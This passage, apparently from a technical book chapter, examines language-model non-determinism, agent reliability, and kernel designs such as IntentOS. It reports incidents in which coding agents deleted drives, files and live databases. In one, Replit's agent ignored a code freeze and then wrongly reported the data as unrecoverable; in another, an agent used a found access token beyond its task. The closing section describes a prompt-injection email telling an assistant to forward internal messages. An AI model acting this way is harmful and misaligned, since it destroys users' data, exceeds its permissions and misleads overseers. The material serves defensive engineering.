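probability of token i = e^(score of i ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score of j ÷ T) over all tokens j

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. At 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's share approaches 100%, so at zero the software takes the token with the highest score without a random draw, which engineers call greedy sampling. Apple's system model samples at random by default, but developers can switch it to greedy sampling.

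Random sampling can be repeatable, because software usually generates random numbers with a formula that produces the same sequence from the same starting value. But developers who use a remote model may have no control over the sampling. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the caller sets.

### Rounding and the size of the batch

At temperature zero, the output should in theory be the same every time. In practice it often isn't, because of the way computers add fractions. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits. Near 1e20 (a 1 followed by 20 zeros), neighbouring numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing. The order of the steps then matters:

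(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding discards the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. These examples come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. The lab also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

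A language model's scores come from very long sums, so something must be changing the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab showed that GPU parallelism is largely not the cause, although many engineers had blamed it because parallel cores may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

The lab traced the variation to the number of requests that a server processes together. Servers batch requests because one pass through the model's weights can then serve many users. Each GPU core can compute whole sums when a batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the GPU routine may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results, which changes the rounding. (These routines are also called "kernels", but they are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system.) The batch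 size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a result, even though their text isn't used to compute it.

To measure the effect, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

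A difference in the last digits matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 350 answers written on a busy server with the same answers written one at a time. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but hardly anything matched after the first difference, because the model chooses each new token based on the text so far.

### Making the output repeatable, and the price

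Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement to one routine.

The widely used server programs vLLM and SGLang now have repeatable modes built on this idea. Gond and colleagues found that one user's need for repeatability can slow down everyone else. Their server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 requests running. When one of those requests required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens with the fast routines, recomputes them in small groups with a fixed order of addition, and goes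 back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests never needed that last step. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast routines and pads each batch to a standard size.

Even with the batch problem fixed, scores can still vary because a server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and may reuse a context cache or rebuild it. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang under all these conditions. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1, but all four showed mismatches of every kind with Google's Gemma 3. Many of these score differences were presumably too small to change a token. Qin and colleagues then built their own server, with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching leave the scores unchanged. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it is slower than the standard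 modes. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it doesn't guarantee the same scores on a different chip.

A personal device that handles one request at a time avoids the batch effect, but it may still reuse a context cache to save time. In vLLM's standard mode, Llama 3.1 gave the same scores with a reused cache as without one in only 3 of 14 comparisons. On a laptop, the answer one app gets could therefore depend on what another app had asked earlier.

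### From different words to different actions

For an operating system, variation in a model's tool calls matters much more than variation in its wording. Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them 0.69. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" scored only 0.52 on arguments.

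Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether a task succeeded. Much of it consisted of different search terms or date formats. This conclusion is hard to apply to deletion, because two runs of the screenshot request could use the same tools in the same order and differ only in one argument, the list of files to delete. One run could then delete the passport photograph while the other keeps it.

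The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones vary too. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer service. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored outcome consistency on each task as (2s - 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more in which one it uses.

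### Does a kernel service have to be deterministic?

A language model's output can vary for the same request, which seems to rule it out as part of a kernel. A kernel service must meet a fixed contract because all other software relies on that contract.

The first premise is true. A successful `unlink` removes the name that the program specified and no other. The second premise is true of most models as companies run them today. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because kernel behavior also varies all the time. When two programs are ready to run, which one runs first depends on what else the machine is doing. Linux deliberately loads programs at random memory addresses to make attacks harder. A `read()` call that requests 1,000 bytes may return 400, and the program has to call it again to get the rest. None of this breaks the contract, which doesn't specify a particular order, address or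 number of bytes.

A contract permits a set of outcomes for each request. Requiring every outcome the component can produce to be in that set is sounder than requiring determinism, because a deterministic component may produce the same forbidden outcome every time.

Some kernel decisions meet this requirement easily. When memory is full, the kernel has to choose a page to move to disk. Any eligible page will do, and a poor choice only slows the system. A learned model could make this choice without endangering correctness, provided that ordinary code limits it to eligible pages. Dubeyko's prototype, which takes recommendations from a model and can ignore them, suits such decisions. A language model would usually be too slow to make them, but that problem is separate from non-determinism.

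The screenshot request is harder because nobody has written down which outcomes are acceptable. The user knows that the passport photograph must stay, but neither the kernel nor the agent has a rule protecting it. Developers can at least guarantee the form of the output. Apple uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a specified format. It could ensure that a model returns only names of files that exist in the Pictures folder, but those names would still include the passport photograph's.

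Sharma and Shah therefore require the code that accepts or refuses the model's proposals to reach the same decision whenever the proposal and the circumstances are the same.

### A repeatable model can be repeatably wrong

Making the model deterministic would not solve the harder problem of getting it to choose the right action. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of a server that returns the same meaningless token for every question, which fully meets their definition of determinism. A deterministic agent that mistakes the passport photograph for a screenshot will repeat the mistake on every machine where the context is the same.

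Repeatability can also help an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page to trick the assistant. If the attacker has a copy of a repeatable model, they can try different wordings in private until one works, then expect it to work on any victim whose context is similar enough. Real contexts contain each user's own files and requests, so the match is rarely exact.

Randomness gives little protection against an attacker who can retry. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 - 0.8^10, or about 89%.

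### Small errors over many steps

An agent's task usually takes many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If p is the probability of an error at one step and n is the number of steps:

probability of an error-free run = (1 - p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in nearly two runs out of three.

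| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same calculation. At a 1% error rate, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 0.1% that rises to about 693 steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though the improvement looks minor on a test of single steps.

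The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. An agent that tries to open a misspelled file name, for example, gets an error message and can try again, so the formula overestimates the chance of failure. It underestimates that chance if an early mistake stays in the context and makes later ones more likely.

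Errors are also not independent when many steps depend on one decision. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of misunderstanding "last month" and then applies its understanding to 100 files. It handles every file correctly in 99% of runs, compared with 37% if each file had an independent 1% chance of error. In the remaining 1% of runs, it gets all 100 wrong. The average is one wrong file per run in both cases, but here the errors all occur in the same run, and a user who has seen fifty good runs has little reason to expect them.

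Checking each step before it takes effect can slow the compounding of errors. If a check catches nine errors out of ten, it cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1% and raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 37% to 90%. *LEAD* (2026) applies a version of this idea to long puzzles, where models fail at simple steps even when they have the right plan. It breaks the task into parts and looks a few steps ahead to check each move.

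### Testing, debugging and certification

Programmers usually test software by running it once on each example and checking the result. That works poorly for agents. If an agent fails once in 100 runs, a single test will miss the fault 99% of the time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models a total of 8,000 times and estimated that evaluations based on one run per task rank models wrongly 29.3% of the time.

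Repeating a test helps, but the number of runs needed rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a failure. For a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. At 20 seconds per run, roughly the time the laptop in the earlier example needs to write forty file names, that would take almost two years. The result would apply to only one request in one folder, and only until the model is next updated.

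Tests should also compare what the agent did rather than what it wrote. In Yagubyan's experiment, fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even when the tool calls were the same, so a test that compares text will fail constantly even when the agent's actions haven't changed. For an agent that deletes files, the test should check which files are gone.

Variation makes real faults hard to recognise during debugging. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and early September of that year. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. One bug came from a compiler, the program that translates source code for the chip, and sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration, but only at certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next,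 and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy to reveal the problem. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, crashed many of the same machines at every restart, which made the cause easier for engineers to find.

Ordinary product changes can also look random. In spring 2026, Anthropic made several changes to Claude that affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. To tell an update from chance, an investigator needs a record of which model version, instructions and settings produced each answer. Sharma and Shah would also record everything the software put into the context. An investigator could then establish what information the agent had, even if the model never produces the same answer again.

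Certification is harder still. Rabanser and colleagues point out that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and that the regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Repeated testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so certifiers also examine the design and the code. Nobody can check a language model's weights in that way. Making the model deterministic would make the tests easier to reproduce, but it would not show that the model handles untested requests correctly. People might reasonably want aviation standards, or something close, for the kernel of a flight computer, though few would demand them of a program that tidies photographs.

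### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Many engineers find this non-determinism less alarming. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable components. Programmers already write dependable software for computers whose caches, threads and memory management behave in ways nobody can predict in detail. Haldar proposes doing the same with language models, using clear specifications, tests, and feedback from people or programs.

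The internet is a good example. Networks routinely lose and damage packets. Each packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which lets the receiver detect most damage and discard the packet. The sender then sends it again. This method depends on a reliable check that takes little computation, a step that can be repeated without harm, and a good chance that a retry will succeed.

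Programming nearly meets these conditions, and Haldar considers it an especially straightforward case. An agent can write code, run the tests and try again if they fail, as long as the tests cover what matters and the code runs somewhere it can do no damage. A system can also save a plan that worked and reuse it, which removes the variation from later runs.

Repeating a request helps less when the attempts share a weakness. Mehta had agents answer questions only when three runs agreed. This raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87 or 88%, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. About one in eight of the answers given was still wrong. If each run were wrong one time in five and the errors were independent, fewer than 2% of unanimous answers would be wrong. The runs evidently made many of the same mistakes, as expected when they share a model and a question.

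The screenshot request only partly meets the conditions. Ordinary code can check that every listed file exists and dates from the chosen month, but not whether the user still needs her boarding pass, and the system cannot try again after a permanent deletion. She must therefore review the list before the first `unlink`, or the system must keep the files recoverable until she does.

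## Checking a model's plan before the kernel runs it, and undoing it afterwards

A system can guard against a model's mistakes by checking its actions before they run or by keeping a way to undo them. IntentOS, the modified Linux in which a model plans sequences of kernel operations, uses both methods to some extent. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built it mainly to make programs faster.

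Programs often need several system calls for one job, and the calls can waste work because each has a fixed purpose. To start another program, Linux software traditionally calls `fork()` to duplicate the running process, then `execve()` to replace the duplicate's contents with the new program. Copying the process's memory records takes up 79% of `fork()`'s running time, and `execve()` then discards the copy.

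### From a request in words to a plan

IntentOS divides the kernel's large functions into smaller ones, which Wang and colleagues call micro-syscalls. They turned `fork()` and `execve()` into twelve micro-syscalls, which handle steps such as creating the new process, waking it and reporting its number to the program that requested it.

A program submits its request through a new system call, `isyscall`, passing a description of the job and a separate list of values. The description refers to the values by position, as in "copy file from arg1 to arg2". The kernel sends the description to LLMSidecar, a component outside the kernel that keeps a catalogue of the available functions and consults the model. LLMSidecar cannot execute anything. It converts the model's answer into a plan, a chain of steps with branches and loops, and gives the plan to the kernel. As the kernel runs each step, it fills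 in values from the list and adds the step's result to the list for later steps to use.

Because the plan doesn't contain the values, the kernel can store it and rerun it on different files without calling the model again. The kernel also stores wrong plans and will repeat them until someone corrects them. Developers can review and patch stored plans, and can request a plan without running it.

The model writes its first plan using only functions as coarse as ordinary system calls, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. If programs use the plan often, the model later tries to replace the plan's steps with micro-syscalls, guided by measurements from the running kernel.

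### What the kernel checks

Before it executes a micro-syscall, the kernel checks the arguments in six ways:

| Check | An example of what the kernel refuses |
|---|---|
| User pointer | A memory address that the program has no right to use |
| Existence | An operation on a process that has already ended |
| Length, offset and overflow | A request to read past the end of a block of data |
| Permission and ownership | An attempt to kill another user's process |
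| Resource limit | One more open file than the program may have |
| Flag combination | Two options that contradict each other |

Plans also refer to the kernel's data through handles, never by address. A handle is an identifier that the kernel looks up in its records, like the number that `open()` returns for an opened file. If a model invents a handle, the lookup fails and no memory changes.

Every micro-syscall must also release any global lock before it returns, even when it fails. Kernel code locks shared data while changing it so that two processor cores can't change it at once. If one step kept a lock and the next step waited for it, part of the system could freeze.

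When a step fails, the kernel stops the plan, frees its resources, reverses the failed step's internal effects and returns an error. Wang and colleagues promise all-or-nothing behaviour for each micro-syscall, which is weaker than promising it for the whole plan. If a plan deletes forty files one at a time and the twentieth deletion fails, the first nineteen presumably stay deleted.

Before the kernel accepts a new plan, the static verifier checks only the plan's loops. It examines each loop's starting condition and how the loop advances to confirm that the loop can end. This prevents a plan from running forever, but still allows a loop with a billion rounds. The verifier does not check whether the steps are in a sensible order or whether they do what the program requested.

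### Accuracy and speed

Wang and colleagues tested the planning on 31 requests involving files, memory and communication. Four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4) produced correct plans 98.38% of the time on average, which is about two wrong plans out of 124 if each model tried each request once. When the models instead received kernel source code and had to write a new system call for each request, they succeeded 66.74% of the time.

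The gap is large partly because putting working functions in order is much easier than writing kernel code. The models in this test also planned only with the coarse functions, so the 98.38% figure is weak evidence about plans made of micro-syscalls, which produce the speed gains.

| Request | Without a stored plan | With a stored plan | Largest gain in a real program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start another program | 56,340 ms | 4.56 ms | A command shell launched background jobs with 17.55% less delay |
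| Delete many files from one folder | 26,477 ms | 4.40 ms | The `rm` command finished 6.97% sooner |
| Read a large file using little memory | 28,816 ms | 8,742 ms | A file search slowed down a web server on the same machine by 75.52% less |

Storing plans is essential because no program can wait nearly a minute to start another one. Even then, a plan must be used many times before it saves more time than it took to make. In the most favourable test of batch deletion, the plan cut the time by 20.69%. For a call that takes 4.40 milliseconds with the plan, that saves about 1.15 milliseconds, so it would take roughly 23,000 calls to make up for 26 seconds of planning. A server that compiles software all day might make that many calls, but a person who deletes her screenshots once a month never would.

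A developer can write a plan by hand and submit it directly with the same result, so the speed doesn't come from the model either. The model helps by saving the developer from having to learn the micro-syscalls.

### Safe for the kernel, wrong for the user

Wang and colleagues state that IntentOS's "safety guarantees are independent of LLM correctness". This is a reasonable description of how the design protects the kernel. Any program may submit its own plan or call micro-syscalls in any order, so the kernel has to treat every plan as potentially hostile. If a model proposes killing another user's process, the kernel refuses, just as it would if a program tried to do it directly. The trusted computing base therefore need not include the model, but it does include every micro-syscall and every check.

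However, the evaluation measures only accuracy, speed and compatibility with four versions of Linux, and includes no attack that would test this protection. An obvious test would be fuzzing, in which a program submits huge numbers of random or malformed plans and watches for crashes. IntentOS needs fuzzing more than most kernel code does, because it lets programs run kernel functions in new orders. Inside the ordinary `fork()`, each internal function runs after the ones that prepare its data. Once these functions are micro-syscalls, a program can call one too early, twice or not at all. The checks have to cover all these cases, because a gap in them would be a kernel bug.

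Even perfect checks would not make the plans correct. Suppose a program uses IntentOS to delete last month's screenshots, and the forty file names it supplies include the passport photograph. The plan would still pass every check. The names are in valid memory and have valid lengths, the files exist, and the account has permission to delete them. The request breaks no resource limit and contains no contradictory options, and the loop ends after forty rounds. The plan deletes the photograph, and the rollback never starts because no step has failed.

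A wrong plan can also damage a program without breaking any kernel rule. The fast plan for starting a program lets the new process briefly use its parent's memory while the parent keeps running. This works because the new process stays inside the kernel until it has its own memory. If a model chose the same options for a process that went on running the parent's code, the two processes could overwrite each other's data. Linux's `clone()` call permits that combination, so a check modelled on system calls would permit it too.

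Wang and colleagues use "safety" to mean a fixed list of things that the kernel must never allow, whatever the request. Engineers can write that list once and enforce it in code. A plan is correct if it does what the requester wanted, so each request needs its own standard. In IntentOS, the only statement of that standard is the sentence that the model interpreted. A verifier would need a second, exact statement to compare with the plan, and a programmer who could write one would need the model less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing errors on unfamiliar requests among the limits of the current design.

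### Schedulers that a model writes

Linux already lets outside code run in kernel mode through eBPF. The eBPF verifier checks memory access and rejects any program that might never finish. Since version 6.12, Linux has accepted schedulers written as eBPF programs, through a framework called sched_ext. *MorphSched* (2026) describes how such a scheduler supplies functions that the kernel calls at set points, for example when a task wakes up. If tasks stall, the framework can shut down the scheduler, and Linux returns to its standard one.

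In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used models to choose and write schedulers. They first gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, full permissions and asked it for a simple scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. Only one attempt in three succeeded. That attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's standard one for some workloads. The agent needed administrator rights, so it could have crashed the machine during testing, as could a newer and better model with the same rights.

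Their system, SchedCP, removes the need for those rights. An agent submits its code, the eBPF verifier checks it, and a second analysis looks for unfairness and starvation, where a task never gets its turn. The eBPF verifier misses starvation because a scheduler can ignore one task forever while using memory correctly and finishing every call. The code then runs in a small virtual machine. If it passes, SchedCP deploys it on a limited scale and restores the previous scheduler if performance drops.

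Using SchedCP, an agent made the Linux kernel compile up to 1.79 times as fast by choosing among existing schedulers. A scheduler the agent wrote reduced the average delay of a set of batch jobs by 20%. On another benchmark, its first choice was worse than the standard scheduler, and the agent needed three more rounds to find a better one.

A bad first choice of scheduler is acceptable because its effects mostly end when the system unloads it. The machine loses some time, and a video call may stutter. But removing a bad plan from IntentOS's store would not restore a file that the plan had deleted.

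### Deletions without an attacker

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), by Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University, collects reports of incidents involving agents between January 2025 and October 2026. The team has no connection with IntentOS. In 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

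*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Of the cases with an identifiable effect, 44% involved overwriting and 39% involved deletion. Of those with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report dramatic accidents, so these figures do not show how often agents cause damage. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives some idea of the rate. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of its file-management tasks while appearing to finish the job.

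In November 2025, a photographer in Greece was using Google's programming agent Antigravity to build a program to sort his pictures by rating. When the agent tried to clear the project's temporary files, it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. This command deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the photographer had switched on a mode in which the agent runs commands without approval. The deleted files also skipped the Recycle Bin, because commands like `rmdir` don't use it. He had backups of most of the files. A rule that confined deletions to the project folder would have prevented the loss.

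Such a rule has to examine where a path leads. In September 2026, a developer told an agent running Claude to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the test copy contained 614 junctions, which look like Windows folders but point to other locations, in this case the originals. While cleaning up, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the project's version history in Git. Every path began inside the test folder, so a check of the written path would have approved the deletions. Making the originals read-only for the agent would have been simpler and more reliable than checking paths.

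A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the agent tested whether the script would protect his home directory. The safeguard correctly flagged the directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's clean-up step then deleted it because both parts of the test used the same variable name. Guillemot recovered most of his data from other sources. If the test had run in a container with an imitation home directory, he would have lost nothing.

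In 2025, Gemini CLI, another Google programming tool, tried to create a folder and move a user's files into it. The command to create the folder failed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. When the destination folder is missing, a move command can treat the folder's name as the file's new name, so each file replaces the one before it. IntentOS's rule of stopping after a failed step would have prevented this, because the kernel stops the plan without relying on the model to notice the error. An option that forbids overwriting would also have worked.

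None of the six argument checks would necessarily have stopped any of these deletions. The paths were valid, and the accounts had permission.

### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when developers agree to change nothing. The customer had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission, but its task seemed to require a change to the database, and it had the credentials to make one. Afterwards it reported that the data could not be recovered, but the customer restored it with a rollback, a feature that Replit's documentation already described, as The Stack points out. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion.

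Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt this incident on an isolated machine. In their version, a user reports a bug in a small application whose tests use the live database. Running the tests recreates a table in that database, erasing 1,206 records. Agents on five models from 2026 erased the records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 runs. Separate development credentials without access to live data would have prevented the original loss, and unlike the customer's instructions, they don't depend on the model obeying.

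Across 108 such reconstructions, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the hazard was absent. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could complete 63 of the reconstructions and repeated the mistake in 12% of runs on them, compared with 15% to 35% for the others. Models seem to be getting better at avoiding these mistakes, though 12% is still high for mistakes that can destroy data.

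One experiment added a warning after each tool's output that described the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would erase live data. This lowered the harm rate for every model, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the harm rate between 83% and 98%. Someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, so the method mostly helps against mistakes that have already happened somewhere.

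Asking the user to confirm actions eliminated the harm in the reconstructions that used this defence, but the user was simulated and approved only what the task required. A person who has already approved dozens of requests that morning is less dependable.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a problem in the company's test environment. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway, which hosted the database, says the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

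At the time, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained the same difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, shortly before the PocketOS incident. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder of PocketOS complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only appeared to be gone and that Railway recovered everything. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to all deletions. A token with narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have made it easy to undo.

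### Snapshots and staged changes

A snapshot records the state of data at a particular moment. A file system can take one almost instantly using copy-on-write, which leaves the existing data in place and writes later changes elsewhere, so only the changes take up extra space. To undo a mistake, the file system goes back to the old data.

*Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling agents, takes a snapshot of the affected file or database before any action that its software classifies as destructive. The classification is the weak point, because a destructive command can look routine. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the agent erased the database by running `make test`, which programmers run many times a day.

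YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this problem by holding back every change. It runs in the Linux kernel, on top of the ordinary file system. When an agent changes a file, YoloFS applies the change to a copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only records the deletion. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, but the original files stay as they were, and the agent cannot apply the changes to them itself. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply or discard the changes.

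YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the side effects looked like part of the job, so the agents kept them, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, but needed the user's attention less often.

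This approach would work well against large accidents. The developer who lost 48,218 files probably would not have approved that list. Git did not protect his files, and Zhong and colleagues explain that it often can't because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

Staging helps less when only one file among forty is wrong, because the user can overlook it just as she can in a confirmation prompt, although she has time to open the files before approving the changes. If she is deleting screenshots to free up space, the space isn't freed until she approves the deletions.

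YoloFS protects only files. The databases in the Replit and PocketOS incidents were on remote servers, where the user's file system cannot hold back a deletion.

### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases have a stronger method, the transaction, which is a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. To move money between two accounts, a bank's database subtracts from one and adds to the other. If the second operation fails, the database reverses the first, and other programs never read the state in between.

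Transactions are hard to use for an agent's whole task. Databases often lock the data involved until the transaction ends. This is fine for a few milliseconds, but a model may take minutes over a task, and other programs that need the data would have to wait. The task may also involve files, a calendar and a mail server, which have no shared way to commit or cancel their changes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

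An older technique gives up the requirement that everything happen at once. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on, that reverses it or makes up for it. If the job fails after step k, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

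T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, then Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The system has to undo an agent's actions in the right order. If the agent creates a folder and then moves files into it, the system has to move the files out before it removes the folder.

*POLAR* describes two systems that apply this idea. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it builds the plan. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse. A compensating action written by a model can be wrong, like any other model output, and the mistake may not show until something else has already failed. For common operations, programmers can instead write and test each action and its compensating action in advance.

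Other people and programs complicate undoing an agent's action. If an agent moves a meeting and a colleague changes her train ticket to fit, moving the meeting back doesn't restore her original ticket. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises a related problem: when several agents change the same data, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. It divides actions into those the system can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last kind.

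### Sent messages, payments and secrets

The next table shows how the possibilities narrow as an action reaches further beyond the user's machine:

| Action | Way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file | Move it back | Nothing, unless another program has used it in its new place |
| Delete a file | Restore it from a snapshot, a staged copy or the bin | Nothing, if a good copy survives |
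| Send a meeting invitation | Send a cancellation | The guests have seen it and may have changed their plans |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient has the original |
| Make a payment | Request a refund | The loss, if the recipient or the bank refuses |
| Send a password to a stranger | Change the password | Anything the stranger read or did before the change |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action compensatable if a later action can offset it. For example, a cancellation can be sent after a mistaken notification. The paper classifies a completed financial settlement as irreversible and warns against an undo button that suggests it can be reversed.

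A computer can undo only changes to things it controls. A file system can restore an old version of a file because it controls both versions. Once an email reaches another company's server, the sender's computer can't delete that copy or make the recipient forget what they have read. A refund is a new payment that someone else has to make. In one of the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues reconstructed, an agent transferred $441,000 from a digital wallet, and restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine could not have recovered the money.

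Restoring an agent's context without undoing its actions can lead it to repeat them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the context, which software can always roll back, from the outside world, which software can restore only in part. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and the system restores its context to just before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicates among the known failures. A payment service can prevent them by ignoring any second request with the same number, provided the software gives each payment a unique number before sending it and stores that number outside the agent's context.

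Actions like these need to be checked before they take effect. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. A delay can also help, because until the action takes effect it is as easy to cancel as a staged deletion. For example, a mail program can hold a message for half a minute, and a bank can hold a payment to a new recipient for a day.

A delay only works if someone notices the mistake in time. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user became aware of the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83%, found out later in 10% and remained unaware in 8%. An empty drive is hard to miss, but a payment of the right amount to the wrong account could easily go unnoticed until the supplier asks for its money.

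## Untrusted text: why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

An attacker without access to a machine can make an agent on it delete files or send money by writing something that the agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks her assistant to summarize her inbox, it reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though she had requested it.

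### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and malware

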